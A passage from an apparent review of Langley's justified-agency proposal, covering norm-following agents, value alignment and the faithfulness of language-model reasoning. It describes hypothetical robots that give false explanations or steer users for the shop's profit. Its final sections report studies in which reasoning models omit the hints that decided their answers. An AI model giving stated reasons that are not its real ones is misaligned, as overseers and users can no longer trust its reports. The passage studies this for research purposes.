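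Total violations fell from about 20 to about 14. Deliveries also fell, because the taxi sometimes waited so long in a safe place that the episode ended. Violations of the two duties about heading somewhere dropped to zero, probably because the taxi can obey them immediately by choosing the right direction. The duty to be at the destination takes many moves to fulfill, and a taxi with a passenger violates it at every step until it arrives, so longer trips may explain why violations of that duty rose. The results show that the module changes the taxi's behavior as intended but considerably reduces deliveries. They do not measure the quality of its explanations.

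### What the taxi's norms need beyond goals

The module uses several structures that an ordinary planner with weighted goals may lack. Some of its norms are definitions. For example, a hurricane counts as an emergency, and the home counts as a safe place unless it might flood. Other norms are permissions, which can cancel a duty. The module also has contrary-to-duty obligations, which arise when the agent fails to fulfill another duty. For example, a taxi that has just picked up a passenger has a duty to be at the destination. It cannot be there yet, so it breaks that duty at once and acquires a second one, to head there.

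A programmer could write the second duty as a conditional goal to drive toward the destination if there is a passenger and the taxi has not arrived. The taxi would behave the same way, but its trace would no longer show that this goal makes up for an unfulfilled duty. A passenger may want to hear that the taxi is hurrying because it is late, which is a different justification from saying only that it is hurrying.

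These structures do not refute the sufficiency hypothesis, because they help the taxi follow norms, and the hypothesis takes normative agency as given. The ranking of values supports Langley to some extent, since the system can use the same ranking to select a move and to explain it. But the structures weaken his main reason for expecting the hypothesis to hold, which is that norms are much like the goals a planner already has.

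Dividing the work between the taxi and the module creates a more serious difficulty. In the hotel example, the module gives the taxi a single move, west. If the taxi kept its own decision trace, the trace would contain only that option. It would omit the hurricane, the duty to the passenger and the rejected move east, so the taxi could not cite the norms that determined its route. An agent whose norms only filter its options may therefore follow those norms perfectly and still be unable to use them to explain its actions.

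The module can supply the missing reasons because it has both the norms and the excluded moves. When it allows two moves, however, the taxi chooses between them using values it learned by trial and error, and the module has no record of why one seemed better. Together, the two parts can explain what the norms ruled out, but not how the taxi pursues its ordinary goal. Langley's hypothesis applies only to agents that can already explain their activities, so this system is relevant to the hypothesis but does not test it.

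Neufeld and van Berkel can also use the module during training, when it punishes violations instead of blocking them. The taxi then learns to avoid the punished moves, but it learns a single value for each move that combines the effects of the norms and the rewards. This makes the norms even harder to recover from these values.

An older design, the Normative Agent Architecture of Kollingbaum and Norman, avoids the problem. As *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes it, the architecture labels actions as forbidden but still allows the agent to choose them when norms conflict. Such an agent could record both the forbidden action and its label. The agents in *PAVE* (2026), which run on language models, weigh a rule against the benefit of breaking it. For a red light, the model is prompted to rate from 1 to 100 how strongly others expect the agent to stop. In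 a separate prompt, it is told to estimate the benefit of driving on and give a one-sentence reason. Langley's trace would need to hold the same kinds of information, though a model's stated reason might not be what produced its number.

### SocialBot and norms that only forbid

Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, use norms as filters inside the agent's planner. In their words, norms serve as "guard rails, rather than motivators". The agent finds a plan for some other reason and carries it out only if it can prove that the plan is permissible. An obligation therefore has the same effect as a permission. If a woman tells the agent that it must share her health conditions with her children, it may tell them if they ask but will not volunteer the information.

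Their program, SocialBot, is built on the cognitive architecture Companion and answers questions about people's likes and dislikes while respecting their wishes about privacy. Users state their wishes in English and often contradict their earlier statements, so most of the theory is about which statement prevails. A later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition. A later prohibition cancels an earlier permission if it covers everything the permission allowed. When a permission and a prohibition overlap only in part, the prohibition applies where they overlap, regardless of which came first.

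In one test dialogue, a user called Plato likes juice and soda. He tells SocialBot not to tell Socrates about his drink preferences, then says that it may share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the correct response is to refuse. Both rules apply to telling Socrates about juice, because the prohibition covers all drinks and the permission does not mention Socrates. In that case, the prohibition prevails.

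The researchers generated 1,536 such dialogues to cover the possible combinations of conflicts, statements and questions, and SocialBot responded correctly in all of them. Because the researchers wrote the correct responses themselves, the perfect score mainly shows that the program applies their rules as intended, not that the users would agree with those rules. Olson and colleagues also note that the test involved only one type of action, sharing a preference, and that the program cannot weigh the wishes of several people against one another.

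SocialBot follows norms without citing them. When it refuses, it responds, "Sorry I can't say," and does not mention Plato's request, although that request is stored in readable form. The program also refuses whenever it cannot prove that sharing is allowed, including when the person has never stated a wish. An honest explanation would therefore have to distinguish refusals based on a stated prohibition from those based only on the default assumption that private information stays private.

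Plato might also object if SocialBot told Socrates that Plato had asked for secrecy. So a norm can restrict the explanation as well as the action, which an ordinary goal seldom does. Langley's hypothesis might still hold if the agent treated answering a question as another action to plan, subject to the same norms. Otherwise the agent would need a separate mechanism to decide which of its reasons it may reveal.

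SocialBot cannot currently handle the hospital drive because it assigns no weight to a guard rail that it could compare with a passenger's life. It is relevant to the hypothesis because it shows that an agent can follow norms without the kind of trace that Langley needs. However, it does not test the hypothesis, because Olson and colleagues did not give it a general ability to explain its decisions.

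### The experiment that is still missing

There appears to be no published lesion study of the hypothesis, though systems now exist that could serve as its two halves. SocialBot has norms but does not explain its actions. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) describes agents that give explanations without treating norms as a separate category. These agents act on beliefs, desires and intentions, and they explain an action by what they wanted, what they believed and which option they preferred.

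Researchers could add norms to such an agent without changing the explanation program. Suppose the nearest coffee belongs to a colleague, and the agent walks to the kitchen because it must not steal. If it explained that it preferred the kitchen because of the rule against stealing, the result would support Langley. If it reported only the preference, the researchers would have to add a fourth category for norms to the existing three. The outcome may depend on how they encode the rule, so they should choose the encoding before they see the explanations.

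The shopping robot is less suitable for this experiment, although it comes closest to what Langley had in mind. A user can remove its rule against stealing and ask what it would have done, but this removes only one norm. Researchers cannot remove the robot's whole mechanism for handling norms without also removing its ability to run the errand, because it uses the same mechanism for both.

Some researchers would also set a higher standard than Langley's. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), agents cite their norms to one another to avoid punishment, so an explanation has consequences for the agent that gives it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) argues that holding an agent to account also requires reasoning about sanctions and how to make amends, and that the judgment may create new norms for the agent to follow. If a robot stole the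 glasses, truthfully explaining which rule it had put first would not make amends to the shop.

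## How the proposal relates to value alignment and to language models

Value alignment is the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values or aims. Langley's 2019 paper starts from the same concern, though it never uses the term. He writes that before society accepts them, intelligent agents must communicate their decisions in ways that convince people "they actually share our aims". He then divides the task into explaining decisions and following norms, but his definitions do not mention shared aims.

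### Shared aims, norms and convincing accounts

Suppose a robot is fetching medicine for an owner with a fever. It values her recovery as much as she does, so it races down the cycle lane and knocks over a cyclist. This robot shares its owner's aims, but it breaks norms, keeps no record of its decisions and cannot explain them.

A robot shopping assistant might obey every law and custom while steering its user toward whichever product earns the shop most, without giving reasons. It follows norms but does not share her aims. Another robot might take the cycle lane to save its battery, then tell its user it was making room for a child on the pavement. She finds the explanation convincing, although the robot broke a norm and was not acting for her benefit.

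An agent with justified agency must follow norms and explain itself truthfully, but it need not share anyone's aims. A shopping assistant of this kind could explain that it recommended the most expensive brand because the shop profits from it and no rule forbids the recommendation. Its owner would then learn that it does not share her aims. Truthful explanations can help with alignment by revealing such mismatches, but they do not remove them.

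Following norms can still serve people's aims indirectly. *HAVA* (Varys, Cerutti and colleagues, 2025) describes society's norms as jointly producing values such as safety, fairness and trustworthiness. An agent that follows the norms would then support those values without holding them. This works less well where the norms have gaps, as in the shopping assistant example.

### Explicit norms and values learned from behavior

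Designers could let an agent learn what people value by watching them, instead of writing norms down. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes behavior and infers the rewards that would explain it. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) responds to a proposal by Stuart Russell and two colleagues to align AI in this way. The approach is appealing because written rules seem too rigid to work across many domains, whereas an agent that learns from examples might adapt.

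Their first objection is that the examples may be bad. They imagine an agent in a shop with $50 and a trinket that costs $30 but is worth $60 to it. Buying the trinket gains the agent 30 points. Stealing it gains 60, minus a penalty of 100 if the agent is caught. Apart from a small deduction for time spent in the shop, stealing therefore scores higher on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 30 percent. An agent that learns from these rewards will steal, and a program that infers values from its behavior will learn to steal too. Most human shoppers would set a better example, but the program has no independent standard for recognizing bad ones.

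The second objection is about accountability. A robot can learn to stand in a queue by watching people do it. If someone asks what it is doing, it might describe what it learned, say that it wants a ticket, or explain how queues work. Arnold and colleagues argue that tracking people's preferences does not capture the differences between these answers. People can also follow the same norm in different ways. One person may call a nurse for a patient in pain and another may hold the patient's hand, but both are following the norm of attending to people in pain. Arnold and colleagues conclude that an agent must represent legal, ethical and moral principles explicitly and use them to make decisions.

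This conclusion is close to Langley's, but an agent can have explicit norms without anyone writing them down. In *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz compare inverse reinforcement learning with a method that infers norms from behavior. They explain how the second method can work even if the observed agent acts strictly on rewards. An agent that learned its norms this way could still cite them. Langley's proposal requires norms that the agent can use and report when it makes a decision, wherever they came from.

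Explicit wording is not enough either, because a robot given the rule "no vehicles on the pavement" may still have to work out whether it applies to a wheelchair. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, argue that learning the spirit of a norm requires both common-sense inference and data.

### Whose norms count

Langley refers to "society's norms" as if every listener accepted the same ones. *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* describes a simulation in which listeners accept different norms. Software agents decide whether to ring their owners' phones, and other agents may punish them for that decision. In one example, Alice's agent rings her phone during a meeting because a relative is calling urgently. Without an explanation, Bob's agent detects only a violation of the norm against taking calls in meetings and punishes her.

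Alice's agent can instead cite two norms: always ring for urgent calls, and always ring for family. Each listener's agent then works out what it would have done, given the norm that Alice violated and any of the cited norms that it also follows. Charlie's agent has a norm about urgent calls but none about family. If it values ringing for urgent calls above silence in meetings, it accepts the explanation. An agent with neither of the cited norms would still punish Alice, even though her explanation was true.

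In the simulation, those affected by an action were much more likely to see it as complying with norms when the agent explained it. Explanations raised the share of actions seen as compliant from 56 to 89 percent in a society whose members gave everyone's interests equal weight, and from 49 to 68 percent in a selfish society.

However, the researchers built some of the benefit into the simulation. A neighbor normally loses one point when a phone rings in a library, but gains one if they accept the explanation. When agents explained themselves, the society that weighed everyone's interests equally adopted the norm of ringing for every call. In the selfish society, agents accepted selfish excuses because they would have done the same. Acceptance therefore shows that the speaker and listener agree, not that the norm is good.

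### When no option satisfies every constraint

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, address a problem much like the hospital drive. They want agents to construct, evaluate and justify courses of action when no option satisfies all the relevant laws, orders, norms and goals. They presented the work at AAAI, seven years after Langley's talk, but do not cite him.

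The ideas in *Computational-level Analysis of Constraint Compliance for General Intelligence* (Wray, Jones and Laird, 2023) overlap with Langley's. The paper's prototype turns a speed limit into a goal of driving below that speed. In one of the paper's examples, the speed limit conflicts with preserving life in a medical emergency. The prototype can detect such a conflict, but it needs further knowledge to resolve it, such as that life matters more than the speed limit. This independently supports treating norms as goals, but not Langley's claim about explaining them.

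The case studies in the 2026 paper involve an autonomous naval ship. In the first, the ship is under urgent orders to return to base. When it is 20 nautical miles from port, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to go back about 10 miles and still reach port. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of an agent that weighed the rescue against the order. With well-chosen weights, the agent seemed to behave sensibly, but it sometimes turned for home after spotting the sailor. This violates a norm that rescue becomes a duty once the rescuer has seen the victim. A policy of never abandoning a sailor in sight did nearly as well at both rescuing the sailor and returning to port.

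The agent that weighs its orders against the rescue could truthfully explain that the orders counted for more, and many people would still be appalled. Langley's conditional values could fix this by treating it as much worse to abandon a sailor once the agent has spotted them. The designers, or the agent itself, would first have to know that spotting the sailor matters.

In the second case, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the naval ship can reach only one in time. It has the same duty toward all four, so it can't choose by ranking its duties. The agent instead estimates how much ransom it can expect to prevent by going to each ship. In simulations, this prevented more ransom on average than going to the closest ship or the one with the highest ransom value.

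In a variation, a memo from command reports that merchant ships of all sizes are now being fitted with water cannons. An agent that ignores the memo may protect a ship that could have defended itself. Jones and colleagues add that the agent should consider the source of its information, since a random social media post deserves less trust than a memo from command.

In the last case, the ship must choose between stopping a pirate attack and inspecting an unidentified object that may drift away. It goes after the pirates and sends an aerial drone, which normally tracks lifeboats, to mark the object with a beacon. Jones and colleagues give no simulation results for this case.

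These examples suggest that a decision trace may need to include more than the options, their ratings and the reason for the choice. To explain itself fully, the ship might have to say why it measured its duty in ransom, why it trusted the memo or how it thought of using the drone. Langley allowed that norms might require richer explanations, and these are plausible candidates. However, the study does not test the sufficiency hypothesis, because the ship in the simulations does not answer questions. Jones and colleagues also relied on their own analysis of what people would expect, not on a survey.

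### Norm-following without utilities

Langley expects agents to follow norms by comparing the values of their options. Leibo and colleagues argue that people's norm-following can be explained without such values. In their theory, a person acts by predictive pattern completion, much as a language model continues a text. The person in effect asks what someone like them does in a situation like this one, and does it.

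In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and likes apples, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that eating apples is forbidden, this becomes less likely, although nobody has assigned a utility to the apple or a penalty to breaking the rule. If the banana were replaced with a plate, she would not try to eat the plate, even without a memory that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is in the weights of her pattern-completion network, the numbers that training adjusts.

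Leibo and colleagues likewise place explicit norms in memory and implicit norms in the weights. They regard even choosing the option with the highest expected value as a norm that some communities teach. They contrast it with the reasoning of expert bow makers among the Hadza people, whose bows are effective hunting weapons. In one study, most of these bow makers justified their designs with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way".

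They consider their theory simpler than theories based on utility because it needs only pattern completion, whereas the others need a process that maximizes utility and a utility function that the modeler supplies. This comparison leaves out the complexity of a network trained on a large body of human culture, which favors their theory. The paper also presents no experiment to decide between the two kinds of theory.

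If the theory is right, people can give genuine explanations for some of their behavior. Alice stores what she was thinking about when she acted, so she could later recall the ban on apples. But her memory would not contain a score for each option, and an implicit norm might leave no trace in it. Leibo and colleagues write that people must rationalize after the fact why they followed an implicit norm. If so, Langley is asking machines for explanations that people cannot always give. He acknowledges that people's reports about their decisions are "seldom perfect", but believes they often give important insight into how people decide.

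### Language models that reason from written rules

Language models are policies learned from large training sets, and nobody can simply read the reasons for an answer from their weights. This makes them the kind of system Langley ruled out, yet they readily produce explanations that refer to norms. For example, a chatbot that refuses to help forge a medical certificate can explain the refusal by referring to fraud, the law and patient safety.

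Many models now produce a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning before the answer. Developers have trained models to apply written rules in this reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) names Constitutional AI, from 2022, as an early example. In December 2024, OpenAI introduced another method, deliberative alignment.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes the basic procedure of deliberative alignment. A reasoning model receives a user's request along with the relevant safety policies, and produces a chain of thought and an answer. Developers then train a model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone, so that it learns to identify and apply the relevant policies without seeing them. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI followed this with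 reinforcement learning, and the resulting model outperformed earlier methods.

Other researchers soon adapted the approach. *STAR-1* (2025) used the published policies of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to write rules for eight categories of safety risk. Its developers paired these rules with requests in 41,000 combinations, had a model generate reasoning and answers, and ended up with a training set of about 1,000 examples.

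*Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) supplies the rules while the model reasons, without further training. The model first receives rules about what makes a response helpful and relevant. Near the end of its reasoning, it receives the safety rules, and it checks its reasoning against all of them before answering. This reduced safety violations with little additional text.

In Leibo and colleagues' terms, this last method makes the norms explicit, because they are in the text the model works from. Deliberative alignment stores the norms in the model's weights, and the model has to reproduce them. Both methods can yield a passage that cites a rule, applies it to the request and reaches a decision. This passage is a decision trace only if it reflects what determined the answer.

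### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. In one common test, they give the model a question with and without a hint, such as a remark that the user favors option B. If the hint changes the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in 2025 tests by Chen and colleagues, reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned the hint in less than 20 percent of their explanations for answers that depended on it. Like the driver who always runs red lights but says he did so for a sick friend, these models often don't give the real reason for what they did.

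Other tests give somewhat better results. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training. That comparison used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which encouraged the models to agree with the user. *Lie to Me* also notes that models can appear faithful while omitting key factors, and that this varies sharply between model families.

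Researchers can also change the reasoning itself, for example by cutting it short or adding a mistake. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not depend on the changed part. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserted errors and found that how much the reasoning affects the answer depends on how difficult the task is.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews other findings that fit this. Two studies from 2025 found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A 2026 study by Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have reached an answer. In the hospital drive, a model might need its chain of thought to compare journey times, but not to judge that a life matters more than a red light. If so, the explanation could be less faithful where it cites norms.

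The most relevant test for Langley's purposes is in a position paper, *Position* (2026). Researchers change the factors that a model's chain of thought gave as decisive and check whether its behavior changes accordingly. Suppose the chain of thought gives a passenger's life-threatening ruptured appendix as the reason for running red lights. Researchers could replace the ruptured appendix with a sprained ankle. If the model still ran the lights, the danger to the passenger's life did not determine its behavior.

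Johnson's Debrief used much the same method on its simulated pilot. *Position* adds that developers can use this measure to train models to be more faithful. A model that succeeds on the training cases might still be unfaithful in unfamiliar ones.

Hint experiments on exam questions are only indirect evidence about how models explain decisions that involve norms.

### Langley's claim about opaque policies

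The experiments support Langley's view that a learned policy's explanations should not be taken at face value. A model's explanation can cite a suitable norm but omit what determined the answer, and a reader may be unable to tell from the text. The shopping robot, by contrast, uses the same rules to choose its actions and to explain them. Designers can also inspect and change those rules one at a time, which is much harder with norms encoded in a network's weights.

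There is also a good case against Langley. The low rates of faithfulness come from particular models and tests, so they do not show that opaque policies can never give genuine explanations. When a model needs its chain of thought to solve a problem, that text is part of how it reaches its decision. Researchers can test the model's stated reasons by changing the situation, even if they cannot read the weights.

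One weakness of agents with explicit rules is that they need a great deal of knowledge to apply those rules well. Wray and colleagues point out that prioritizing constraints requires general knowledge of the world. The shopping robot and the taxi avoid this difficulty because their worlds are tiny. Language models have much more of this knowledge, and might infer that spotting the sailor changes the ship's duty even if no designer had written a rule for it.

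Langley's claim therefore holds for explanations that nobody has checked, but it goes too far if it means an opaque policy could never have explainable agency. Repeated tests could give good evidence that a model's explanations match its real reasons. A model that follows norms but gives inaccurate explanations does not refute the sufficiency hypothesis, because it lacks one of the two abilities the hypothesis assumes.
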